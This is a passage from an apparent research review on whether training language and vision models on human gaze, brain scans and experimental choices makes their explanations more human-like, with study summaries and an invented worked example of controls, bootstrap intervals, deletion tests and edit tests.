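However, besides rewarding human-like reasons, the combined reward gave the judge feedback on several specific flaws in each pair of responses, while the verdict reward only marked its verdict right or wrong. The combined reward also favoured reasons that cite evidence. Either difference could improve a judge even if its reasoning became no more human-like. Training a version with rewards for specific, accurate criticisms that the experts had *not* made would show how much of the gain depends on matching people.

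## Has training on cognitive data made models' explanations more human-like?

People who mark keywords have to know, or guess, what led them to a judgement. Their gaze, brain activity and choices don't depend on that knowledge, so some researchers train models on these cognitive data instead. The clearest success so far has been with models that answer questions about images. After training on human gaze, one such model highlighted places closer to where people look than a comparable model did. But most of its improvement also appeared without gaze data, and many studies of this kind of training don't compare the model's explanations with people's.

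### The case for supervising the process

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) explains why training on recordings of brain activity and detailed behaviour might help models learn how to reach a decision as well as what to decide. Ordinary training rewards a model for the right output, which it may reach by a shortcut that fails on new material. Process supervision also trains the model on the steps towards the output. This has improved language models' reasoning in mathematics, but good examples of the steps are slow and expensive to collect. The recordings might supply the missing steps because brain activity and behaviour reflect a decision while someone is making it.

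Mineault and colleagues see particular promise in tasks that people can do but can't explain. A driver may brake in time to avoid an accident without being able to list the cues they reacted to. They also mention moral judgements, which are hard to label, and mental states such as intent or malice, which may not match a person's outward behaviour.

However, an eye tracker records positions and times, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records slow changes in blood oxygen across the brain, so someone still has to work out which parts of the recording belong to the decision. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that many kinds of visible behaviour provide at most about 10 bits of information per second, while the fMRI studies they list reached 3 to 7 bits per second at a much higher cost. They therefore recommend finding a use for which brain data add something to behavioural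 data before collecting brain data on a large scale. In 2024, they knew of no clear case in which training on brain data had helped in a way directly relevant to AI safety.

Gaze is easier to collect. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) lists 23 works that use gaze or similar data for tasks from sarcasm detection to question answering. Some add reading times to the model's input or use them to change its attention. Others arrange the words in the order a reader looked at them, or train the model to predict reading times as a second task. Only eight of the 23 works used real recordings. Most of the others used another model's predictions of where people would look, so their models learned from people only indirectly. The works usually aimed to improve task performance, which doesn't require more human-like explanations.

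### Gaze as a guide for visual reasoning

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the model's stated evidence became more human-like, and it included unusually good controls. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is open-weight and takes both images and text. It answers a question about an image by writing out its reasoning, with coordinates for the places it refers to.

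An eye tracker recorded 58 people as they solved 7,109 problems: 2,312 questions about charts, 2,652 counting tasks and 2,145 searches for something in a crowded picture. The researchers used 6,411 of these trials for training and kept 698 for testing. For each training trial, a much larger model was given the image, the question and the person's fixations (the points where their eyes rested), and it wrote a solution that included coordinates. It did this without being given the correct answer, and the researchers threw out solutions that were wrong or contradicted themselves. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write such solutions from the image and question alone.

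The reasoning in these examples is therefore a model's, and only the locations come from people. The participants had also described their reasoning aloud, but some explained much more than others, so Sarch and colleagues used these recordings in only one of their six conditions:

- *No gaze*: the larger model wrote its solutions without any fixations.
- *Shuffled gaze*: it had to write a reasoning step for every fixation, but the fixations came from a different trial.
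- *Raw gaze*: the examples consisted of the fixations themselves, mixed with what the person had said.
- *Every fixation*: the larger model wrote a step for each of the person's fixations.
- *Selected fixations*: it could leave fixations out but couldn't add other places.
- *Flexible guide*: it could leave fixations out and add places of its own.

#### How they measured alignment

The alignment score compares the points in the model's answer with a person's fixations on the same image. The program places a smooth bump on each of the model's points and adds a low, even background, which produces a map *q* of where people might look. The score is

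$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

where *h* are the person's *N* fixations and *u* is the value of a completely even map. A score of 0 is no better than the even map, and each additional bit doubles the average value that the map gives to the places where the person looked.

Suppose the model's output is a single point, and half of the person's fixations fall exactly on it while the rest are far away. With one setting that Sarch and colleagues used, a direct hit scores 4.3 bits and a distant miss −1.3 bits, so the average is 1.5. For their main results, they used 336 of the test trials to choose the width of the bumps and the height of the background separately for each condition, then calculated the score on the other 362. If a model's points don't help predict fixations, the best choice is an almost even map, so its score is close to 0.

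The table gives accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks of charts, counting and search, and alignment in bits per fixation. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the examples and then continued with reinforcement learning:

| Training examples | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Alignment, fine-tuned | Accuracy, after reinforcement learning | Alignment, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
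| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Shuffled gaze | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Raw gaze | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Selected fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Flexible guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |

#### What the gaze data added

After fine-tuning, the model that imitated every fixation had the highest alignment but was hardly more accurate than the original model. It often returned to the same places, which interfered with its reasoning. People look at things again partly to avoid having to remember them, and a model with the whole image available has less need to do this. A model that used gaze as a flexible guide had lower alignment, but its accuracy was almost ten percentage points higher.

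The results with shuffled gaze show that the content of the recordings matters. The model trained on shuffled gaze was as accurate as the one trained to imitate the correct fixations, but its alignment was 0.01 instead of 1.04. This contrast exaggerates the benefit of gaze, because training a model to highlight irrelevant places leaves it with lower alignment than training it without gaze. Compared with the model trained without gaze, imitating every fixation added 0.33 bits of alignment, and the flexible guide added 0.13.

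A second shuffled control supports the smaller figure. The larger model received the wrong fixations as a flexible guide, with instructions to rely on the image if the two disagreed. Alignment was 0.68 and accuracy 63.4%, both close to the results without gaze. The model evidently did not use most of the misleading points.

Reinforcement learning then raised the no-gaze model's alignment from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, a gain of 0.28 and about twice what the flexible guide had added during fine-tuning. The reward was almost entirely for correct answers, with a small part for the right format and nothing for matching human gaze. Alignment probably rose anyway because the evidence for an answer is often in one place. Comparing two bars in a chart requires looking at them, so a model that gets better at such questions will tend to point where people look.

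Most of the gain in alignment did not require gaze data. Alignment rose by 0.69 bits, from 0.46 in the original model to 1.15 in the final model with the flexible guide. The no-gaze model went through the same procedure without any human fixations and gained 0.53 bits, about three quarters as much.

Higher accuracy doesn't always bring closer alignment, however. Sarch and colleagues also trained the original model by reinforcement learning alone, with no example solutions. Its accuracy was 66.7%, higher than that of any fine-tuned model, but its alignment was only 0.60. The example solutions seem to have taught the model a way of pointing that reinforcement learning could then improve.

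The best evidence that gaze had an effect is the difference in alignment that remained between the final models. Both had 68.8% accuracy, but alignment was 1.15 with the flexible guide and 0.99 without gaze. The gaze-guided model didn't score higher just by naming more places. When the researchers counted only the first ten points in each answer, 54.8% of human fixations had one of its points nearby, compared with 49.6% for the no-gaze model.

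The final model scores 1.15, against a human ceiling that Sarch and colleagues put at 1.97. They describe a reference that takes the ten places where a person's eyes rested longest in half of their fixations and uses them to predict the other half. This is a demanding standard, because a second person looking at the same picture would probably match the first less well than the first person's own fixations do. The final model may therefore be closer to the agreement between two people than the gap suggests.

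#### Whether the reasoning changed too

The alignment score uses the coordinates that the model writes, so it measures a self-explanation. It doesn't include the order or length of the fixations, or the model's internal attention. Sarch and colleagues show a few examples where the model's attention is concentrated near the coordinates as it writes them. This suggests that the model processes those parts of the image at that moment, but its answer may still depend on other parts.

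In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from OpenAI, judged whether one randomly chosen point in each of 1,500 answers fit the text around it. The image supported the claim and the point was on or near the thing described in 74.9% of the gaze-guided model's answers and 70.5% of the no-gaze model's. The gaze-guided model's explanations were more accurate about the image, which is useful to a reader who wants to check them, but this doesn't establish that the model relied on the evidence it cited.

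The style of reasoning changed more. Another model counted how often the final models' texts contained certain kinds of behaviour, compared with the original model:

| Behaviour in the reasoning text | No gaze | Flexible guide |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring another part of the image | +1.0 | +3.9 |
| Dividing the task into steps | −4.1 | +18.7 |
| Going back over earlier observations | +15.7 | +2.8 |
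| Checking a result | +25.7 | −6.6 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points. The gaze-guided model looked around before answering, while the no-gaze model tended to answer quickly and then check. These differences remained after 400 steps of reinforcement learning without gaze, so the human data had a lasting effect on the text. Sarch and colleagues chose which behaviours to measure after looking at people's fixations. They reported no comparable rates for people, so it is unclear whether people check their results less than the no-gaze model does.

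With the flexible guide, Gemma 3 4B also moved closer to human gaze, from −0.03 to 0.51, as did MiMo-VL-7B, from 0.04 to 0.65. Neither model was trained without gaze for comparison, and the results for Qwen show how much of such an increase might have happened anyway.

### Gaze in the attention of chart and code models

In *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts and made 4,638 maps of where the students had looked. They then trained four models to answer the questions, using explanation regularisation to train the models' attention directly on these maps instead of on marked keywords.

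Training on both answers and gaze produced much more overlap with human gaze than training on answers alone. For InternVL2-8B, the correlation rose from −0.02 to 0.42, and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.9%. For ChartGemma, which had already learned from more than 120,000 charts, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.44, but accuracy hardly changed (72.5% and 72.7%).

The correlation is weak evidence of a change in reasoning, because Salamatian and colleagues scored the same attention they had trained. The correlation also depends on how much they blurred the gaze maps. For the smallest model, a wider blur raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49 but lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.5%, below the 62.6% it reached without gaze data. The model had learned to spread its attention over large areas, which matched the blurred maps but didn't help it find the relevant bar or line.

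A better test was to hide parts of the charts. The table gives the accuracy of InternVL2-8B:

| Chart shown to the model | Trained on answers | Trained on answers and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Areas people looked at, blurred | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Areas people looked at, masked | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Other areas, blurred | 64.1% | 66.8% |
| Other areas, masked | 62.9% | 63.7% |

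The advantage of gaze training disappears when the areas people looked at are hidden but remains when the other areas are blurred. This suggests that the trained model gets more information from the areas people looked at. The effect of masking is harder to interpret, because masking the other areas also removed most of the advantage. The gaze-trained model may also use evidence in those areas, or it may handle masked charts less well. Training a version on gaze from the wrong charts would help show how much of the improvement depends on where people looked.

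Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EYEMULATOR*, used recordings of where 27 programmers looked while reading and writing Java. They calculated how often programmers looked at each type of code element, such as a variable declaration or a loop, and what they tended to look at next. They then trained six small language models on other code, giving more weight to tokens that programmers would probably look at. Part of each weight depended on the token's rarity rather than on gaze.

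Gaze-based training did better in all 36 combinations of model, task and amount of data, although Zhang and colleagues chose which EyeMulator run to report in each case, which may inflate the gains. One control used random weights. On code completion, a Llama model with a billion parameters got 81.9% of answers exactly right with ordinary training, 84.4% with random weights and 85.1% with the full method, so random weights gave about three quarters of the improvement. They did much worse than the full method in the four other tests, which used different models. For example, DeepSeek-Coder translated 65.7% of programs exactly with the full method and 52.4% with random weights. The gaze-based weights therefore probably carry some useful information.

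In their main results, Zhang and colleagues don't compare the trained models' attention with programmers' gaze. They report some general measures of attention for the Llama model, and these barely changed. On code completion, for instance, average focus went from 0.80347 to 0.80345. Zhang and colleagues present the method as mimicking human visual attention, but their evidence is mostly about better output.

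#### A closer match without gaze training

A model can also come to fit human reading better without training on cognitive data. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, used recordings of about 50 people who read five science articles in an fMRI scanner with an eye tracker. For each model, they trained regressions on its attention weights to predict brain activity and how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to an earlier one.

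Among LLaMA models, the fit to both eye movements and brain activity improved as size increased from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Training a model to follow instructions made no difference when size was the same. The fit may have improved because attention in larger models falls less often on the first word or the previous word, patterns that Gao and colleagues didn't find in readers' eye movements. It may also have improved because larger models have more attention heads. The 65-billion-parameter model has 64 in each layer and the 7-billion-parameter model has 32, which gives the regression twice as many values to use. Testing on new sentences reduces this advantage but may not remove it.

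These results seem to conflict with those of Mouratidi and Poesio, who found that Llama 3.1 matched reading times much less closely than the far smaller BERT. But Mouratidi and Poesio mostly compared a model's scores directly with gaze, whereas Gao and colleagues used a regression to select the most useful attention heads. A large model may contain more information about how people read without giving the most weight to the words that readers look at longest.

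### Brain scans

Training on brain data is the most direct way to pursue the hope that Mineault and colleagues describe, but the first test on moral reasoning failed. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on ETHICS (a collection of situations with moral labels), on fMRI scans of people making moral judgements, or on both. They then measured accuracy on ETHICS and a "BrainScore", which is high if a model's internal activity can be used to predict people's brain activity.

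Larger models generally did better on both measures, but fine-tuning did not significantly improve the BrainScore. This is a more basic failure than matching the brain better without reasoning differently. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, and they recommend recording each person for at least ten hours because scans are so noisy. The result is therefore weak evidence that such training can't work, especially for today's much larger models. Even a higher BrainScore wouldn't show that a model gives human-like reasons, because the score only compares internal activity.

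Mineault and colleagues describe a more successful experiment, in which researchers trained three kinds of speech model on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models then matched language areas of the brain better, relied less on low-level features of the sound and improved at tasks such as speech recognition. The training changed how the models process speech, but speech recognisers are not expected to explain why they recognised a particular word, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training makes explanations more human-like.

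In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) studied deductive reasoning, in which a conclusion follows from given statements. They used fMRI scans of people doing such tasks to find directions in which to shift a language model's internal activity. They applied these shifts both while the model was answering and as part of its training. Across ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, and the benefit carried over from one type of reasoning to another. Xiao and colleagues report that training on text alone did not account for these gains.

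This result supports the use of brain data much more than the moral-reasoning study does, but the reported gains are in accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' explanations became more human-like. The match between models and brains was also weaker within a single type of reasoning than across all types together. If the brain responds differently to problems about space and problems about categories, a model that also treats the two kinds differently could predict many of the differences between scans, even if it solved each problem differently from people. The overall match may therefore depend partly on recognising the type of problem, and the match within a type is a better test of whether the model follows human-like steps.

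### Choices in experiments

Choices are cheaper to collect than scans, and some of the work that trains models on them has been quite successful. Mineault and colleagues describe image models that learned from people's judgements about which pictures are most alike. These models came to group things more as people do and coped better with unfamiliar images. But similarity judgements are about how people organise what they see, and a model can learn them without giving any reasons.

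The best-known language model trained on cognitive data is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned an existing model on people's choices in psychological experiments, and it predicted behaviour better than specialised psychological models. The training penalises only errors in the predicted choice, so it doesn't reward good explanations. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training still improves a model's stated reasons, and whether reinforcement learning improves them more.

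Their data were 14,564 choices between gambles. In one example, people could take $27 for certain, or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, had to predict what percentage of people would choose each option. Zhu and colleagues trained one version on the percentages in the ordinary way and one in the style of Centaur. A third version learned by reinforcement learning and had to write out its reasoning before it made a prediction. The main part of its reward was

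$$R=1-|o-p|$$

where *o* is the share of people that the model expects to choose the second option and *p* is the actual share. If 71% of people chose it and the model predicted 60%, the reward would be 0.89. A smaller reward encouraged the right format, but nobody told the model which reasons to give. It could earn more only by writing reasoning that led to better predictions.

All three versions predicted new choices about equally well, with a typical error of around 12 percentage points, compared with 26 for the original model. Zhu and colleagues also gave the original model each version's reasoning with the final prediction removed. Its typical error fell from 26 to 15 points with reasoning from the reinforcement-learning version. It didn't improve at all with reasoning from the Centaur-style version or the ordinary one, so these two had learned to predict people's choices without learning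 to give useful reasons for them.

The swap also worked in reverse. When the reinforcement-learning version had to continue from the original model's reasoning, its error rose from 12 to 26 points. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on the preceding text. Most studies of self-explanations can't show this much. However, the reasoning often ends with a conclusion about what people will choose. Removing the formal prediction may leave that conclusion in place, so the swap doesn't show that the reasons before the conclusion produced the prediction.

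#### Reasons that follow the data

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning reflected *human* choices in particular by replacing them with synthetic ones. In the first synthetic set, everyone chose the option with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. The gamble above has an expected value of 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70, so everyone would choose it over the certain $27. A model trained on these choices soon wrote mostly about calculating and comparing expected values. The model trained on real choices also did these calculations, but it referred more to the dislike of risk and losses and to the appeal of a certain gain.

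This is good evidence that the choices used in training shape the reasons a model writes. Training on random choices had a more extreme effect. The model learned to predict 50% every time, and its reasoning turned into gibberish in several languages.

A third synthetic set shows that a model can predict choices almost perfectly and still give mostly wrong reasons for them. Zhu and colleagues built this set so that choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each option had, with the simpler option being more popular. After training, the model scored about 0.97 out of a possible 1 at predicting these choices. It also mentioned complexity more often, but complexity rose only from about 16th to 6th place among the reasons it gave, and most of its reasoning was still about factors that had no effect on the choices. They suggest that the model was influenced by its instructions, which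 asked it to act as a psychological theorist and predict what people would do.

With real choices, nobody knows the correct reasons, so this kind of error is much harder to detect. The people who made the choices had not explained them, so Zhu and colleagues had no human reasons to compare with the model's. They asked 20 volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, to compare the new model's reasoning with the original model's. The volunteers found the new model's reasoning more reasonable in 61.5% of cases, a modest gain in plausibility.

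The model is also explaining what *other people* would choose, so even a correct explanation would describe their reasoning and not its own. It probably learned the ideas it uses, such as loss aversion, from psychology texts before it saw any of these choices. Zhu and colleagues doubt that a model trained with their method would have discovered prospect theory, the best-known account of how people treat gains and losses, if the theory had not already been in its training data. The same training failed with a smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which did not learn to compare expected values and predicted choices much less accurately.

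## How can a before-and-after comparison show that reasoning changed?

A model's overlap with human-marked keywords can rise after training on cognitive data for several reasons, most of which don't involve more human-like reasoning. A researcher can rule out many of them by comparing the trained model with copies that had just as much training but no useful cognitive data. If the model still matches people better than those copies do, the next step is to edit the texts and see whether its answers change as people's do.

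An invented study will serve as the example. A researcher has recordings of people's gaze as they read film reviews, and trains a language model on these recordings as well as on the usual labels, "positive" and "negative". New people then mark keywords in other reviews, and the researcher compares their marks with the model's attributions. Each part of the comparison deals with a rival explanation for a higher overlap:

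| Step | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Score the model before training | It already matched people this well |
| Train a copy on ordinary task data for just as long | Any extra practice at the task raises overlap |
| Train a copy on shuffled cognitive data | An extra training signal helps even if it has no connection to the text |
| Use new people and new texts for the keywords | The model learned particular texts or the habits of particular people |
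| Use several attribution methods that played no part in training | Training changed one kind of attribution and little else |
| Run deletion tests before and after | The attributions changed, but the model depends on the same words as before |

### Choosing the controls

The researcher should give the copy with ordinary training the same reviews, labels and number of training steps as the other copy, and put as much effort into tuning it. This control matters because Fayyaz and colleagues found that training on labels alone can bring attributions closer to people's marks.

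For the shuffled copy, researchers pair each review with the gaze recording from a different review. The recordings still look like human gaze, but they no longer show which words people looked at in that review. Outperforming this copy is weak evidence on its own, because shuffled gaze left Sarch and colleagues' model far less aligned with people than training without gaze did. It would also help to train a copy on reading times calculated from word length. If that copy does as well as the one trained on real gaze, the model may only have learned to favour long words. When the training data are human choices, researchers can replace them with synthetic ones, which changed the reasons that Zhu and colleagues' model gave.

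The test texts must be new to every copy. Zhu and colleagues divided their data by choice problem, so that repeated measurements of one problem never appeared in both the training and the test set. The people who mark the keywords should also be different from those whose gaze the model learned from. Otherwise the model could score well by learning the interests of a few readers.

### How much of the gain comes from the cognitive data?

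Suppose the researcher gets these averages:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Model before training and people | 0.20 |
| Model after ordinary training and people | 0.28 |
| Model after training on shuffled gaze and people | 0.26 |
| Model after training on real gaze and people | 0.34 |
| One person and another | 0.50 |

The raw gain is 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14, which is nearly half of the original gap between the model and people. But ordinary training alone produced a gain of 0.08. The gain over the best control is

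$$0.34-0.28=0.06,\qquad \frac{0.06}{0.50-0.20}=0.20$$

So the real gaze data account for a fifth of the original gap. Kappa already corrects for chance, so subtracting a chance level is unnecessary.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if a model selects the same share of words as a person, copying some of the person's decisions and making the rest independently, kappa equals the share of decisions it copies. By this measure, the model trained on real gaze matches people as well as if it had copied 34% of their decisions, compared with 28% for the best control.

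Kappa can't reach 1 if the model and the person select different shares of words. When people mark 30% of the words and the model selects only 10%, kappa can't exceed 0.41, even if people marked every word the model selected. Training that only changed how many words the model selects could therefore raise kappa. To avoid this, the researcher can take the same number of top-ranked words from each version of the model.

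### An interval for the difference

The 0.06 comes from a limited number of reviews and annotators, and another sample would give a different figure. Suppose 20 people each marked the same 200 reviews. The researcher can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times:

1. Draw 200 reviews at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
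2. Draw 20 annotators in the same way, and keep all of each person's marks on the chosen reviews together.
3. Calculate the average kappa with these annotators for the model trained on real gaze and for the control, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Each round should draw whole reviews, because the words within a review are not independent. Anyone who also recalculates the human ceiling in each round should skip pairs that compare an annotator with a duplicate of themselves, since those would agree perfectly.

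Both models have to face the same reviews and annotators in each round. A review with very obvious keywords raises both scores, and this effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts them. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) gives the general formula for two scores *X* and *Y*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Suppose each kappa has a standard error of 0.03 and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.019, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.10. If the researcher had tested the two models on separate samples, the covariance would be zero and the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.14, so the same gain of 0.06 would be compatible with no effect.

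Keeping each annotator's marks together usually widens the interval, as it should. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested this on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated a comparison between a model and a worse version of it, with 30% of the responses altered at random. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations. Ignoring the raters' habits therefore made the evidence look stronger than it was.

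The problem is worse when different groups of people rate different batches of texts. On a set of online comments rated in batches of 20, Pandita and colleagues needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to find a significant difference in accuracy once they accounted for the batches. A researcher with such data should resample the batches before resampling the people and texts within them. This is only possible if the dataset records who marked what, and many public datasets don't.

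Klein and colleagues show how hard it is to distinguish small differences in kappa from noise. They studied whether image models and people get the same pictures right, and found that the interval for a single kappa was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures. When they reanalysed well-known benchmarks, the general difference between people and models remained, but many of the differences between models were not significant.

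#### Training the models again

The interval from 0.02 to 0.10 describes two particular trained models. Retraining them with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, would change both models slightly. *When +1% Is Not Enough* recommends training both versions with the same seed, recording the difference, and repeating this with other seeds. Suppose five such pairs give differences of 0.11, 0.02, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.01. The average is still 0.06, but a standard 95% interval based on these five numbers runs from about 0.01 to 0.11.

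*The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples together, using the same draws for both models. Resampling the annotators too would cover all three sources of uncertainty. In the invented study, the combined interval could easily include zero, in which case the researcher would need more training runs to be sure of the gain.

### When one version is more accurate

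Chan and colleagues point out that people mark keywords as reasons for the correct label. A model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore increase its overlap with those keywords without changing how it handles any review it already got right.

This could explain the entire gain in the invented study. Suppose that both the control and the model trained on real gaze have an average kappa of 0.40 on reviews they classify correctly and 0.10 on the others. If the control classifies 60% correctly and the other model 80%, their averages are

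$$0.6\times0.40+0.4\times0.10=0.28,\qquad 0.8\times0.40+0.2\times0.10=0.34$$

The difference is exactly 0.06, although the two models match people equally well on both kinds of review.

A fairer comparison scores both models only on the reviews that both classified correctly. In this example, both would score 0.40 on those reviews and the gain would disappear. Scoring each model on its own correct answers doesn't solve the problem, because the more accurate model would then be scored on harder reviews as well.

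This analysis should supplement the full one, not replace it. Reviews that both models get right tend to be easy, and leaving out the rest removes every review on which the training corrected an answer. Those may be the cases in which the reasoning changed. The researcher could also compare versions that are equally accurate, as Sarch and colleagues' final models are. One way to get such versions is to stop one model's training earlier.

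Accuracy causes a similar problem when researchers compare errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, which uses kappa to measure whether two classifiers get the same items right and wrong. If one classifier gets everything right, its error consistency with the other is zero, however accurate the other is. A model that improves until it makes almost no mistakes will look less human by this measure, even if it has learned a more human method. Klein and colleagues recommend using items that people get right about half the time.

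### Attributions and deletion tests before and after

If the researcher trained the model's attention to match human gaze, gradients, LIME and Shapley values are better tests than attention. The researcher should choose the methods in advance and report the results from each.

Deletion tests can show whether the model's output depends more on the marked words after training than before. The researcher compares the drop in confidence after removing these words with the drop after removing the same number of unmarked content words. If training on real gaze made the output depend more on the marked words, the difference between the two drops should grow more than it does in the controls.

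Raw drops in confidence are not directly comparable between models, however. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, explain why with two simple models that add up fixed weights for four words:

| Weights of the four words | Average drop as words disappear, most important first | Largest possible average drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

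Both word rankings are perfect, but the model that relies mostly on one word gets the higher score. Training that leads a model to rely on fewer words could therefore make its explanations look more faithful without making them better. In real language models, the largest possible score varied even more, averaging 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any deletion order would give, and rescaling so that these become 0 and 1. Both models in the table then score 1. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so for longer ones they use a search that keeps the most promising orders. The correction changed which models ranked as most faithful. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses a method that takes less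 computation, dividing each model's score by its score for a random baseline.

Since deletion tests can disagree with one another, the researcher also has to decide beforehand whether to rely on comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

### Editing words for people and models

Deletion tests show what the model depends on, but comparing its behaviour with people's requires both to respond to the same edits. The researcher makes two edited copies of a review, changing a word that people marked in one and a word they didn't mark in the other. A separate group of people then reads each version, including the original, so that nobody's answer depends on having seen another version.

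The film sentence from earlier, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout", could produce these invented results. They show the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who call the sentence positive and in each model's probability for "positive":

| Edit | People | Ordinary training | Real gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" to "clumsy" (marked) | −60 | −35 | −50 |
| "thin" to "dreadful" (unmarked) | −10 | −35 | −15 |
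| "plot" to "story" (unmarked, same meaning) | 0 | −10 | −2 |

The control differs from people by 20 points on average, and the model trained on real gaze differs by about 6. The control reacts as strongly to "dreadful" as to "clumsy", while people react much more strongly to "clumsy", which describes the acting. People's answers also change a little when "dreadful" replaces "thin", even though nobody had marked "thin". The standard should therefore be how people respond to an edit, not whether they marked the word.

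The harmless edit from "plot" to "story" shows how much a model reacts to any change of wording. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control for pictures. An image editor removed an object from each picture and, in a separate run, processed pictures with instructions to leave the content unchanged. Removing objects changed the models' answers more than processing alone did, so traces left by the editor can't explain the whole effect. The paper also measures changes in probability, because removing one object rarely changes a model's top answer.

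#### An edit test of Centaur

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran an edit test on Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in experiments, and on Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was built from. They changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral acts by editing a few words or even a single letter. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". The 374 human participants rated either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

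People's average rating of the beard example rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, hardly changed its rating, which went from −3.90 to −3.82. Llama and Centaur reacted more strongly to the edits overall, but still much less than people did:

| | Average size of change | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
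| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Both models matched people almost perfectly on the original descriptions, so those items alone would have given no reason for doubt. The edited descriptions revealed a large difference from people, which training on about 10 million human responses had barely reduced.

The result covers only 30 items and one kind of judgement, so Centaur may have become more human-like elsewhere. The average size of change also ignores direction, so ratings that moved the wrong way would still count as change. Some of the edited descriptions are strange, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". A model might treat such a word as a mistake and rate the act the writer seemed to mean. The instructions told people and models that odd wording was not an error, but this may not have been enough.

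### The housing study

Survey experiments that vary one detail of a question are edit tests too. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 people in the US who had answered questions about affordable housing. When the edit moved a proposed development from 2 miles to an eighth of a mile from the respondent's home, people's support fell by 0.47 points on a four-point scale. Support fell by 1.21 points for Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 0.17 for Mistral 7B.

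A model's average response to edits can look human even when its responses for particular groups or texts don't. Among people, support fell by 0.285 points more for homeowners than for renters, and in Qwen 2.5 14B's answers it fell by 0.242 points more. But the difference in Qwen's answers was too small for Republicans (0.044, compared with 0.335 among people) and too large for Independents (0.500, compared with 0.326). Researchers should therefore compare the responses one by one before averaging them.

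#### Asking for a rationale first

Cai and colleagues also tested whether asking for an explanation changes the answer. Three models answered 90 matched sets of prompts, each in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. Each set had four questions about support and voting, which gave 360 comparisons per model and format. The table shows how often the answer differed from the one in the choice-only format:

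| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

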